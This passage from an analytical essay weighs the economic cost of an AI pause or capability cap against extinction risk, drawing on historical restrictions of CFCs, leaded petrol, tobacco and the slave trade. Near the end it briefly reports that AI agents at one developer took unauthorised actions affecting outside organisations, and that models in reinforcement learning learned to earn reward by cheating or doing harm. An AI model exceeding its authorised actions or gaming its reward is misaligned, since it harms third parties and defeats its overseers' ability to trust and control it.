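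The danger of losing control also restrains states only while it lasts. If researchers learned to make powerful agents reliably obedient, *q* would fall and the same systems would be worth more to an army. A state's own AI would become less dangerous to it but remain just as dangerous to its rivals.

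## How much economic value would a pause or a capability cap cost?

Most of AI's value is civilian, so businesses, workers and patients would bear most of the cost of holding it back. Critics often charge every proposal with everything AI might ever be worth, but the proposals take away very different amounts:

- A pause only delays the gains from better models. Companies go on selling the models they have, and customers go on finding uses for them.
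- A permanent capability cap removes whatever models above the limit would have added, every year, for as long as it lasts.
- A full ban also withdraws the models already in use, along with everything that their further spread would have added.

Much work could continue during a pause. *How much benefit does a pause pace cost us*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a pause in which developers fine-tune existing models (train them a little further for a particular job), improve the software around them and build new kinds of companies that use them.

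### The cost of a delay

Suppose AI adds *g* percentage points to economic growth every year for *T* years. (Here *g* stands for growth, not for the gain in the rule for holding back.) After *T* years, yearly output is about *g* × *T* percent higher than it would have been without AI. If a pause puts everything off by *D* years, the world spends *D* more years without that final gain. Before any discounting for time, and as a percentage of one year's output, the loss is

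loss ≈ *g* × *D* × *T*

The economist Dambisa Moyo, in *AI引发的经济放缓阴影* ("The Shadow of an AI-Driven Slowdown"), cites an International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimate that AI could add up to 0.5 points a year to world growth over the next ten years, raising it from 3 to 3.5 percent. At that rate, a one-year delay would, for most of the decade, keep output half a percent below the path it would have followed, which is about as much as the world economy normally grows in two months. Over ten years the loss would total 0.5 × 1 × 10 = 5 percent of a year's world output, or about $6 trillion, given world output of roughly $120 trillion.

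If AI instead adds 5 percentage points to annual growth, the same delay costs 50 percent of a year's output, or about $60 trillion. With compounding, the cost is closer to 61 percent.

Both figures assume that a pause delays all of AI's gains. Let *s* be the share of *g* that comes from the spread of existing models. A pause doesn't delay that share, so the loss shrinks to (1 − *s*) × *g* × *D* × *T*. If existing models supply half of the gains, the cost of a one-year delay falls to 2.5 percent of a year's output in the first case and 25 percent in the second.

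The table compares the three kinds of restraint over thirty years. It assumes that *s* is one half and that *T* is ten years, and it ignores compounding.

| Policy | Loss if AI adds 0.5 points a year | Loss if AI adds 5 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| One-year pause | 2.5% of a year's output | 25% |
| Permanent cap at today's level | 62.5% | 625% |
| Full ban | 125% | 1,250% |

Under the cap in the first column, output falls behind over ten years until it is 2.5 percent lower than it would have been without the cap, and it stays that far behind for the next twenty. The total loss is 12.5 + 50 = 62.5 percent of a year's output, 25 times the cost of the pause. Using the cost of a ban to argue against a one-year pause overstates the pause's cost by a factor of fifty. A cap somewhat above today's models would cost less than the table shows, because companies could still improve their models up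 to the limit.

A one-year pause could delay AI by less than a year, because chipmakers would keep making chips and AI companies could use the extra computing power to make up part of the lost time when they resumed. But the delay could be longer than a year, because research teams might break up, as reactor builders' crews did when orders stopped coming. The formula also leaves out the recession that might follow if data-centre construction suddenly stopped.

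### Why estimates of the gain differ so much

*The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026) reports forecasts that AI will add between 0.1 and 30 percentage points to yearly economic growth over the next decade. By 2035, the highest and lowest forecasts differ by nearly a quadrillion dollars.

One of the lowest is from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, who published *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* in 2024. He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI will change by the average saving on those tasks. About 20 percent of tasks, weighted by value, looked exposed to AI, and he expected firms to find it worthwhile to automate just under a quarter of these within ten years. That leaves 4.6 percent of tasks. With savings of about 15 percent on each, productivity rises by

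0.046 × 0.15 ≈ 0.7 percent

over the whole decade, and output by about 1 percent. Goldman Sachs had been more optimistic in 2023. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes its forecast that widespread adoption could raise yearly world output by 7 percent, or almost $7 trillion, over ten years, which works out at 0.68 points a year. The bank assumed that AI would affect far more work and that most displaced workers would find other jobs.

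These two forecasts are now mainly of historical interest. Acemoglu based his estimated savings on experiments with early chatbots and coding assistants, before agents could carry out long tasks.

The IMF's figures vary. In April 2025 it expected AI to raise world output by around 0.5 percent a year until 2030, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI economic gains likely to outweigh emissions cost says IMF* (2025). In a Reuters report carried by AL24 News, its chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, also gave a medium-term range of 0.1 to 0.8 points a year, depending on how fast countries adopt AI. At 0.8 points, a one-year delay would cost 8 percent of a year's output. For productivity alone he gave 0.1 to 0.4 points, and Lokmat Times quotes him telling reporters that the gains were not yet visible in national figures.

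A McKinsey study published in October 2026 compared the cost of labour with the cost of using AI, including human checking and rework, for tasks in 831 occupations. Where AI was cheaper, the differences added up to $2.52 trillion a year, or about 2 percent of world output. EconoTimes' *McKinsey Models $850 Billion Cut to AI Work Value Under Higher Costs* (2026) stresses that this is the value of a set of tasks, not a forecast of growth. The estimate leaves out what firms would spend on training and reorganisation.

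If using AI cost 30 percent more, McKinsey's figure would fall by a third, to $1.67 trillion. A pause could make AI cheaper to use, because a company that stops training new models can use the idle chips to serve customers. If so, more tasks would be worth automating, which would offset part of the value lost to the pause.

Some sceptics' own estimates imply larger gains than they seem to realise. *From AI boom to economic bust*, an Oxford researcher's article in the Korea Times, dismisses talk of a boom. It argues that doubling productivity in manufacturing, law and banking would raise total output by only 20 percent, because those sectors make up about a fifth of the American and British economies. If spread over ten years, that rise would add about 1.8 percentage points to annual growth, more than three times the IMF figure that Moyo cites.

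The highest estimates come from models in which AI substitutes for workers in general. An economy can build computers much faster than it can raise workers, so if computers can do the work, output can grow as fast as the supply of computers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, published one such model, GATE, in 2025. In GATE, investment buys computing power, which lets AI do more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. With the default settings, growth reaches double digits long before AI can do every task. Amodei has predicted that American growth will rise from about 2 percent to 10–15 percent. In July 2026 sixteen Nobel laureates signed a statement warning that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026).

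The table shows the cost of a one-year delay under each of these estimates, assuming that the extra growth lasts ten years and none of it comes from existing models.

| Estimate | Added growth | Cost of a one-year delay, in percent of a year's output |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | About 0.1 points a year | 1 |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | 0.7 | 7 |
| IMF range | 0.1–0.8 | 1–8 |
| Productivity doubles in a fifth of the economy | 1.8 | 20 |
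| Amodei, for the United States | 8–13 | 110–230 |

The differences are probably wider than they look. Someone who expects half a point a year is mostly thinking of tasks that existing models can nearly do, so much of the gain would come during a pause anyway. Growth of 10 percent a year would need models that can replace workers and researchers almost everywhere, and a pause would delay nearly all of it. In the formula, *s* tends to be large when *g* is small. A pause would therefore cost much more if AI is an extraordinary technology than if it is an ordinary one. More people also worry about losing control of AI if it is extraordinary.

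### Has anyone priced a pause?

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much a pause would reduce world output. Someone who asked about this on the Effective Altruism Forum had not seen great analysis either. Several people have estimated the cost of something similar.

*Financial costs of an AI pause* (2026), a blog post by an investor, offers a guess at how a pause would affect markets. It assumes that a pause would at first cut spending on training by 90 percent, and that cheaper chips would partly offset this by encouraging people to run existing models more. The investor expects interest rates of about 7 percent in 2029 with a pause and 11 percent without regulation. The version on the discussion site LessWrong specifies that the pause would last two years under an international agency. A reader replied that investment leaving AI would move into the next-best industry. That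 would reduce the loss to the economy, but not to the shareholders of AI companies.

Slightly limiting AI capacity might have a net benefit. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models AI systems that divert some resources away from people, and owners who don't take all of this harm into account when they invest. At the capacity the market would choose, the last unit costs 0.200 to install, in units of well-being, but its benefit to society is only 0.141. Welfare is highest with 14 percent less capacity and falls with deeper cuts. These numbers are illustrative, and with two sectors instead of one, more AI capacity can be better.

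*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) comes closest to estimating what a slowdown would cost. It models an AI company over the 18 months in which its models go from automating software engineering to beating top human experts at nearly everything. At full speed, the company uses half its computing power for research on stronger models, 45 percent for customers and 5 percent for safety research. Most of the other numbers are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, including a 75 percent chance that people permanently lose control of AI if development runs at full speed.

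In Gan's cheapest policy that keeps the risk under a monthly ceiling, the company does only safety research for 7.5 months. It then follows its original development path, 7.5 months late. Because its computing power doubles every six months, it can then keep to the original pace with 21 percent of its chips instead of 50 percent. Customers lose 4.1 percent of the value of the company's services over five years, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 8 percent. If the regulator can't rule out that safety research is about 30 percent less productive than assumed, the policy must be stricter, and customers lose 13 percent.

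Over the first two years, customers lose about half the value in the cheaper case and all of it in the stricter one. The loss looks small over five years because later services are worth much more. In Gan's analysis, the company serves no one while it studies safety, so an ordinary pause, with existing models still on sale, would cost customers less at the start. Gan measures the value of one company's services, not GDP, and accounts for rivals only by limiting any delay to twelve months.

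Even people who expect explosive growth may favour a pause. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who heads the AI Futures Project, proposes that the United States and China pause frontier research together. "We're not exactly de-growthers," he told Semafor. His group's plan still includes unprecedented growth, but later and, he hopes, more safely.

### How much risk is growth worth?

In 2024, Stanford economist Charles Jones calculated how long a society should run an AI that makes it rich but might kill everyone. In his main example, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent risk of human extinction each year it runs. Society can switch it off at any time and keep the wealth already gained.

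Let *v* be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones starts with *v* = 6, so people value a year of life at six times what they consume in it. Running the AI for another year adds 10 percent to consumption and brings a 1 percent chance of losing lives worth *v* times consumption. It is worth continuing as long as

0.10 > 0.01 × *v*, which means *v* < 10

As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so *v* rises. The result depends heavily on how fast it rises. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, then *v* after *t* years is 6 + 0.1*t*, and it reaches 10 after 40 years. By then people would be about 55 times as rich, but they would have run a one-in-three risk of extinction.

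The answer is very different if well-being flattens out faster as people get richer. Under another common assumption, *v* equals 7 times consumption minus 1, with consumption measured as a multiple of its starting level. *v* then reaches 10 when people are only 1.57 times as rich, after four and a half years and a total risk of about 4 percent. Economists have no agreed way to choose between the two assumptions for incomes that nobody has ever had.

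The yearly risk in this example never changes, so society can only run the AI or stop it. But many people want a pause to make AI safer. Suppose a pause halved the risk to 0.5 percent a year. Under the second assumption, society would then run the AI for 11 years and become three times as rich, for a total risk of about 5 percent. A pause that lowered the risk would therefore increase the wealth people could gain from AI before the danger outweighed the benefit. Jones also found that people should accept much more risk if AI lowers the death rate as well as raising incomes.

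American regulators usually value preventing one death at $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, as Jones explains in an article from Stanford's Graduate School of Business (2026). That is more than annual American output per person, which is about $86,000, so even a 1 percent risk would justify spending that is "economically large and meaningful".

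A pause that costs 5 percent of a year's output costs each American about $4,300. At $10 million per life, it is worth its cost if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least 0.043 percentage points, or about 1 in 2,300. A pause that costs 50 percent of a year's output would have to lower the risk by 0.43 points. The $10 million figure is based on small risks to individuals. People may well put a higher value on preventing everyone's death at once, in which case a smaller reduction in risk would justify the pause.

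These thresholds are low, so the case against a short pause has to rest mainly on the claim that it wouldn't reduce the risk, rather than on lost output. That is a serious objection, because rivals might carry on, or nobody might learn anything useful in the extra time. Gan finds that if safety research achieves nothing, limiting the computing power for research raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people live with dangerous models for longer. An early pause can lower the risk even if safety research achieves nothing, because the company has more computing power later and gets through the dangerous stages faster, but this assumes that moving faster isn't itself dangerous.

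### Learning before adopting

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by Acemoglu and his colleague Todd Lensman, gives another reason for going slowly. Society learns about a technology's harms over time, and firms that have rebuilt themselves around it cannot easily go back. Adopting it early therefore gives up the chance to avoid a mistake. They conclude that adoption should start slowly and usually speed up as confidence grows.

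Their most surprising result is that it can be better to adopt a technology more slowly when it improves faster. For example, suppose a new technology will bring 5 this year and has a 90 percent chance of being safe, in which case it brings another 100 later. If it turns out to be harmful, it causes damage of 40 to those who have already adopted it. Waiting a year reveals whether it is safe.

adopt now: 5 + 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 40 = 91

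wait: 0.9 × 100 = 90

Adopting now is slightly better, but waiting becomes better if the technology improves twice as fast. The later gain and the later damage then both double, so adopting now brings 5 + 180 − 8 = 177 and waiting brings 180. Waiting still gives up only this year's benefit of 5, but it now avoids possible damage of 8 instead of 4. This result depends on damage growing along with productivity, which seems plausible for misuse, since a more capable model helps criminals as well as customers.

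Joshua Gans, another economist, replied that if harms show up only when people use a technology, slow adoption also delays learning about them, so faster adoption may be better as long as firms can reverse it. This objection is stronger against a ban than against a pause, because during a pause millions of people would still use existing models. Everyone would learn from that use, though not about the dangers that appear only in stronger models.

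### The deaths that delay would cost

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the harm of delay in lives lost. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure most of what kills them. He compares building it to risky surgery for a patient who will die without the operation. He considers only the interests of people alive today, which he calls a "person-affecting" perspective.

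Bostrom starts from a life expectancy of 40 more years for the average person. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, people could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Let *x* be the chance that building it kills everyone. Building it immediately gives a longer expected life than never building it if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, so *x* < 97 percent

This figure depends on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence adds only 20 years to life expectancy, the highest acceptable risk is 33 percent. The figure also compares building superintelligence now with never building it, but few people who want a pause want a permanent one.

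When delay makes AI safer, another year of waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than an average person's chance of dying that year, multiplied by the chance that the launch would have gone well. Suppose the risk is 20 percent and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year, so the first year of waiting lowers it by 2 percentage points. In Bostrom's model, the yearly chance of dying is 1 in 40, or 2.5 percent, and multiplying that by the 80 percent chance of a good launch gives 2 percent. The gain and loss from waiting a year are almost equal, and he recommends waiting about eight months. If safety research halves the risk each year, the best wait is 2.6 years.

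Bostrom's 2.5 percent annual chance of dying is too high for the next few years, because he assumes the same chance every year, while most people alive today are young and will die decades from now. At 170,000 deaths a day, 62 million people die each year, about 0.76 percent of the world's population. With that rate in the same rule, the first year of waiting loses 0.76 × 0.8 ≈ 0.6 points and gains 2. Waiting remains worthwhile until the risk falls to about 7 percent, which takes around ten years. The population would age in the meantime, so the best wait would be a little shorter, but still many times eight months.

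Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, so for many of his scenarios he recommends building it quickly and then waiting some months or a few years before using it widely: "swift to harbor, slow to berth." He also thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years if people became confident that, without superintelligence, anti-ageing medicine would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90 percent within five years. Some of that medicine could come from specialised AI that a capability cap would allow.

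When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, a reader objected that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a faint hope of immortality. Others pointed out that people alive today want their children to have good lives and don't want the world to end. Bostrom replied that he does not hold the person-affecting view as a complete ethics and wanted to work out what it implies. He added that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on future ones. That is true, but the person-affecting view gives future people no weight at all, which is very different from valuing them less. Even a modest weight would strengthen the case for a long wait, because extinction would prevent all later generations from existing, while a delay of a few years would prevent almost none.

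Some people would also lose more by waiting than others. Bostrom notes that people who are old, sick or poor have more to gain from an early launch than people who are young and comfortable. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an earlier analysis of the same trade-off, finds that humanity could rationally accept risks of a few percent, and that people who care only about their own survival should accept even larger ones. If the leaders of AI companies care only about their own survival, they will want to move sooner than the public should want to. Age doesn't determine people's views, though. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, calls this kind of argument for speed "abhorrent" because he fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

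## How were profitable products restricted against their makers' wishes?

A pause might be good value for the public and still never happen, because the companies that would lose by it can defend themselves better than the public can. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a group would gain *V* in total from a change in the law, and that winning the change costs *C* in lawyers, research and lobbying. A member who would receive a fraction *F* of the gain will pay for the whole campaign alone if

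*F* × *V* > *C*

A rule might cost five manufacturers $500 million a year between them and save 200 million people $5 each. The public would gain twice as much as the manufacturers would lose. But each manufacturer has $100 million at stake and would spend $10 million fighting the rule, whether or not the other four helped. Hardly anyone will give up a weekend to campaign for it to save $5, especially since people who stay at home would get the $5 too.

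Most industries contain few firms. Of 421 American trade associations in metal products, 153 had fewer than 20 members. Consumers and taxpayers are far more numerous, and Olson put them among the groups that "suffer in silence". However, he argued that while an industry tends to win on matters that concern mainly itself, such as a tariff, business as a whole has as much trouble organising as any other large group, and it had failed to stop progressive taxes and welfare laws.

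Bruce Yandle, an economist who reviewed proposed regulations for the American government in the 1970s, noticed that industry representatives were sometimes afraid he would succeed in getting rid of a costly rule, which Olson's argument doesn't predict by itself. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains this using the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because their competitors have to shut. In Yandle's theory, moral campaigners give politicians a respectable reason to act, and firms that gain from the rule bring money and organisation. Yandle later called the theory "crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, though by then other economists had applied it to subjects ranging from antitrust law to trade agreements.

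If both ideas are right, makers will usually manage to protect a profitable product from restriction, and most exceptions will be cases where another firm, or the makers themselves, can profit from it.

### CFCs

CFCs and leaded petrol came from the same laboratory at General Motors, and the engineer Thomas Midgley promoted both. In 1924 he washed his hands in the lead additive in front of reporters to show it was safe, according to Multinational Monitor (1990), a campaigning magazine. In 1930 he breathed in a CFC and blew out a candle with it.

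CFCs were safe to breathe but dangerous in the upper atmosphere, where, as two chemists proposed in 1974, their chlorine would destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont, which had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, promised to stop making them if credible research showed a significant threat. Meanwhile it asked Congress to wait two or three years for more research and warned that CFCs supported 200,000 American jobs. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes what followed as a losing struggle. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would drop CFCs from its spray cans. Other companies followed, and federal agencies then phased out most aerosol uses.

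This first restriction did go against the makers' wishes. DuPont and other American producers lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market because of it, while European governments let their companies carry on. Everyone else could adapt easily because spray cans also work with other propellants.

DuPont then resisted further limits for several years, and stopped funding its research on substitutes because nobody would pay more for them while CFCs were legal. British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. In June 1986, DuPont's own scientists calculated that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario they tested, and that September the company publicly supported international limits. A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC production by the end of the century.

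By then CFCs were a poor business. The loss of the aerosol market had left the industry with too many factories, and prices had not risen faster than inflation for more than a decade. The substitutes would sell for 5 to 10 times as much, and few companies had the skill to make them. At seven times the price, selling only 40 percent of the old volume would still bring in 2.8 times the old revenue. Customers could afford the higher price because the gas is a tiny part of the price of a refrigerator.

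In the rule for holding back, *s* is the profit from the substitute. A company that gives up the old product loses only *g* − *s*, so it should want a ban if *s* is larger than *g*. But DuPont could not earn *s* by acting alone, because customers would have bought cheap CFCs from someone else. It needed a law that also bound its competitors, so it was both the restricted firm and the bootlegger, the party that profits from the restriction.

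Profit doesn't explain the whole change. DuPont wanted a slow transition, and on 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, refused three senators' request to stop making CFCs. *Du Pont*, a campaign group's case study, quotes his letter: "scientific evidence does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". Eleven days later an international panel of scientists reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere, and later that month DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs entirely. DuPont has since described this as a voluntary decision based on science. Maxwell and Briscoe think that the 1986 decision had already settled the matter, and that the company knew regulators were about to speed up their timetable. They conclude that the politics, the science and the profits were all necessary.

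Giving up CFCs was a small sacrifice. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* put the market at $2.7 billion a year. DuPont's share was about $600 million, according to the same newspaper's *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*, or about 2 percent of the company's total sales of roughly $30 billion. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that the American cuts would cost up to $40 billion over a century and prevent 3.7 million deaths by 2075, as the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Urges Curbs on Profits From Ozone Treaty* reported. Even so, DuPont warned in January 1990 testimony, collected by the Cry Wolf Project, that ending production by mid-1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption". The next year its executives urged the EPA to go faster, and the United States moved its deadline to the end of 1995. A maker's forecast of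 what a restriction would cost is therefore weak evidence of the actual cost.

### Leaded petrol

In 1921, General Motors engineers found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking. Within a few years experts warned about lead poisoning, but the additive spread around the world. By about 1980 it released some 280,000 tonnes of lead a year, more than any other human source.

Peter Newman, an academic who also campaigned against leaded petrol, tells the story in a chapter of Koretsky and Stegmaier's *Technologies in Decline* (2023). Octel, the British company that made the lead additive (later called Innospec), paid for research that made the science look less settled than it was. In 1995 it distributed brochures saying that only cars with catalytic converters should use unleaded petrol, and that lead from cars was "not significant in terms of effects on human health". It also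 bribed officials in poorer countries to keep buying its products, and pleaded guilty to bribery in American and British courts in 2010.

Unlike DuPont, the makers of lead additives had no better product to switch to, and they lost because carmakers stopped needing the one they had. Lead ruins the catalytic converters that carmakers fitted to meet new smog limits, so new cars had to run on unleaded petrol. General Motors, which had sold its half of the main American lead additive company in 1962, announced in 1970 that it would design engines for unleaded fuel. Once carmakers needed unleaded petrol, public health campaigners had a powerful ally in them, much as the Baptists had in the bootleggers.

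The rules still worked badly for a time. Unleaded petrol cost more, and Yandle complained in 1983 that drivers were filling up with leaded to save money and ruining their catalytic converters. Evidence from blood tests finally settled the American case. Between 1976 and 1980 the average lead level in Americans' blood fell by more than a third, closely following the fall in lead sold in petrol. In 1985 the EPA ordered a cut of about 90 percent in the lead allowed in leaded petrol.

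Japan was the first country to finish phasing out leaded petrol, in 1986, and Algeria was the last, in July 2021. Sales continued because older cars still used it, and Newman blames the delay on both the industry and governments that waited for those cars to wear out. Leaded petrol was sold for about a century, although refiners could replace it at modest cost. One in three children worldwide still has too much lead in their blood, from petrol and other sources. Leaded petrol is nevertheless a better counterexample than CFCs, because the companies that depended on it fought the phase-out to the end and lost.

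### Tobacco

Cigarettes are the most profitable of the three products and the only one still on sale almost everywhere. Smokers spend over $700 billion a year on more than five trillion cigarettes, and tobacco kills more than seven million people a year.

Studies published in 1950 in Britain and the United States linked smoking to lung cancer. The heads of the big American tobacco companies met in New York in December 1953, and the next month they ran a joint statement in hundreds of newspapers that cast doubt on the evidence and promised to fund research. This closely fits Olson's theory of collective action, since a handful of firms each had enough at stake to pay for a campaign, while the people who would get cancer twenty years later were not organised and mostly did not know they would get it.

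The American government required warnings on cigarette packets from 1966 and banned cigarette advertising on radio and television from 1971. The companies had offered to give up broadcast advertising. Since 1967 broadcasters had been required to carry free anti-smoking messages alongside the advertisements, and these were hurting sales. Most of the free messages ended when the advertisements did, so the companies had a reason to want the ban that campaigners wanted.

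In 1998, the four largest cigarette companies settled lawsuits with 46 states for about $206 billion over 25 years. The companies raised prices to pass the cost on to smokers. Because the states now received a payment for every packet these companies sold, they passed laws to stop small rivals from undercutting them. State budgets came to depend on cigarette sales.

Taxes, smoking bans and a 2003 World Health Organization treaty have done much to reduce smoking. About 42 percent of American adults smoked in 1965 and about 11 percent do now. Bans on selling cigarettes have worked less well. Fifteen American states banned sales between the 1890s and the 1920s, and all had repealed their bans by 1927. Bhutan banned sales in 2004, had persistent trouble with smuggling and allowed them again in 2021. More recently, governments have tried to ban sales only to people born after a certain year, which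 spares existing smokers. New Zealand passed such a law in 2022 and repealed it before it took effect.

Tobacco best supports the claim that nobody gives up profitable products. Companies that sold little besides cigarettes kept selling them for over seventy years after evidence of harm appeared, helped by their customers' addiction and the tax revenue from sales. Tobacco also shows that a state can greatly reduce the use of a product without banning it.

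### A state that paid: the slave trade

The slave trade was a practice, not a technology, so it can't show whether people give up technologies. It bears on the narrower question of how much a state will pay to restrain itself and others.

Britain outlawed its own slave trade in 1807 and then spent sixty years suppressing other countries' slave trades. Before the ban, British ships carried 52 percent of the enslaved people taken across the Atlantic, and British colonies, which depended on slave labour, produced 55 percent of the world's sugar. Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), estimate that suppression cost Britain about 1.8 percent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867, and that Britain lost about 5,000 people, mostly sailors who died of disease.

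| Cost to Britain | Percent of national income a year |
|---|---|
| Naval, legal and diplomatic effort | 0.05 |
| Compensation to slave owners after emancipation | 0.09 |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08 |
| Lost slave trade, including supplies to traders | 0.55 |
| Lost exports to West Africa | 0.17 |
| Lost exports to the British West Indies | 0.54 |
| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23 |
| Dearer sugar for British consumers | 0.24 |

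(The items add up to 1.95 percent. The stated total of 1.78 seems to leave out the exports to West Africa, perhaps because they overlap with the supplies to slave traders.)

Most of this estimate is business that Britain might have kept, so it depends on guesses about how British trade would have grown. The effort itself cost one-twentieth of one percent. Britain also didn't knowingly accept the full cost in advance, because it expected other countries to follow quickly. Instead they took over the trade, and Britain's share of world sugar fell to 15 percent by 1850. Parliament could then have abandoned the naval patrols, and some members tried to. Research by Gwee and Tan, described in Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), found that principled opposition to the trade explained votes for the patrols better than anything else.

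That fits poorly with both Olson's and Yandle's accounts. The West Indian planters were few, rich and well organised, and they lost to a mass movement whose members paid higher prices for sugar. Kaufmann and Pape looked for material benefits to Britain and found no significant ones. They argue that the core of the movement, Protestants outside the established church, saw abolition as part of cleaning up their own society, and that at several moments a mainstream faction needed their support badly enough to trade votes for it. Olson had allowed for something like this when he noted that people who expect an incalculably large benefit may contribute even if their own share is tiny.

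If AI adds half a percentage point a year to growth, permanently capping it at today's level would cost an average of about 2 percent of output a year over thirty years. Britain bore nearly that much for twice as long. If AI adds 5 points a year, the cap would cost ten times more than anything Britain accepted.

### The conditions that recur

| | Profitable substitute for the same firms | Share of the makers' revenue | Outcome |
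|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Yes | About 2 percent at DuPont | Worldwide phase-out |
| Leaded petrol | No, but carmakers gained from the change | Most of Octel's, little of the oil companies' | Off the roads after a century |
| Tobacco | Not until e-cigarettes | Nearly all | Taxed and restricted |

Restricting a product is much easier when its makers can profit from a substitute, so such cases barely weaken the claim that profitable technologies are never given up. DuPont, for example, gave up a product but kept the profits by selling a substitute. Maxwell and Briscoe warned that climate policy would lack this advantage, because its costs would fall on a few industries while its benefits would be spread thinly.

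The share of revenue at stake also matters. DuPont could absorb the loss of two percent of its revenue, while the firms that fought restrictions longest had little else to sell. DuPont's case is therefore weak evidence about companies whose main product is under threat, and an AI developer's models are nearly its whole business. Octel did lose a fight over its main product, but only after larger industries had changed sides.

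Cases of measured harm are stronger evidence against the claim. Measurements of chlorine over the Antarctic and lead in children's blood replaced general worries with evidence that regulators could defend in court, and profits did not protect the products indefinitely. But measurement could take decades to have an effect, as with tobacco companies, which lost the scientific argument long before they lost much business. In each case the harm had already happened, so these examples are no help with a danger that people hope to prevent.

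States' ability to enforce their rules weakens the claim most. American regulators banned CFCs from most aerosols when DuPont, which made CFCs, had nothing to gain from a ban, and eventually no government was willing to keep buying lead additives for motor fuel. Enforcement usually had to reach beyond one country, though. The Montreal Protocol banned its members from buying CFCs from non-members, and Brazil enforced its own ban on importing slaves only after Britain sent warships into Brazilian ports in 1850.

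## Do AI companies gain or lose from restraint?

DuPont accepted a ban on CFCs partly because it could sell the replacement. An AI company has no replacement to sell, so Olson's and Yandle's reasoning implies that it would fight any serious limit on its models. Some AI companies do, but in 2026 the two leading developers also stopped parts of their own training, and their chief executives called for a slower pace.

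### Who gains from speed

A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic earns money from its current models and spends a great deal on training the next one. Slowing down would cost it future sales but save it money now. Chip makers and the cloud companies that rent out computing power would lose revenue if developers spent less. Several of these companies also own shares in developers, as Microsoft does in OpenAI and Amazon and Google do in Anthropic. Governments want the growth and tax revenue from AI, and an edge over rival states.

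Much of the risk falls on people who get none of this. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Workers are exposed too. The economist Raghuram Rajan argued in Mint that the cost of training pushes developers to show revenue quickly, and that replacing employees brings in revenue faster than redesigning their jobs.

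Much of the AI industry's political money goes toward opposing regulation. According to lobbying disclosures, Meta spent about $26 million on lobbying the federal government in 2025, Nvidia nearly $5 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic about $3 million each. The industry has committed more to elections. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes state AI laws, started in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million, mainly from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a safety law for frontier models. Meta set aside about $65 million for state elections.

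On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour regulating AI. Known funding against new rules is several times the funding for them. Olson would expect that gap, but he would not have expected one of the largest developers to fund the side that wants regulation.

### What the companies stopped

Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. It comes after pretraining, when the model learns from a huge amount of text. Fortune (2026) reported that both companies blamed part of their trouble on reinforcement learning, because a model can learn to earn the reward by cheating or doing harm.

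| Made public | Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks (its largest planned run waited until 28 August) |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Its riskier reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks |
| Late September | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, until 1 October |
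| 28 September | OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January |

OpenAI's August pause followed the attack on Hugging Face. The company first halted research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let them resume one by one. On 7 August it also announced that its unreleased Astra model might have reached the highest level of hacking risk defined in its safety rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI could be the first leading developer to commit to slowing work on its own model because of cyber risk. Work on customer products continued throughout, and OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September.

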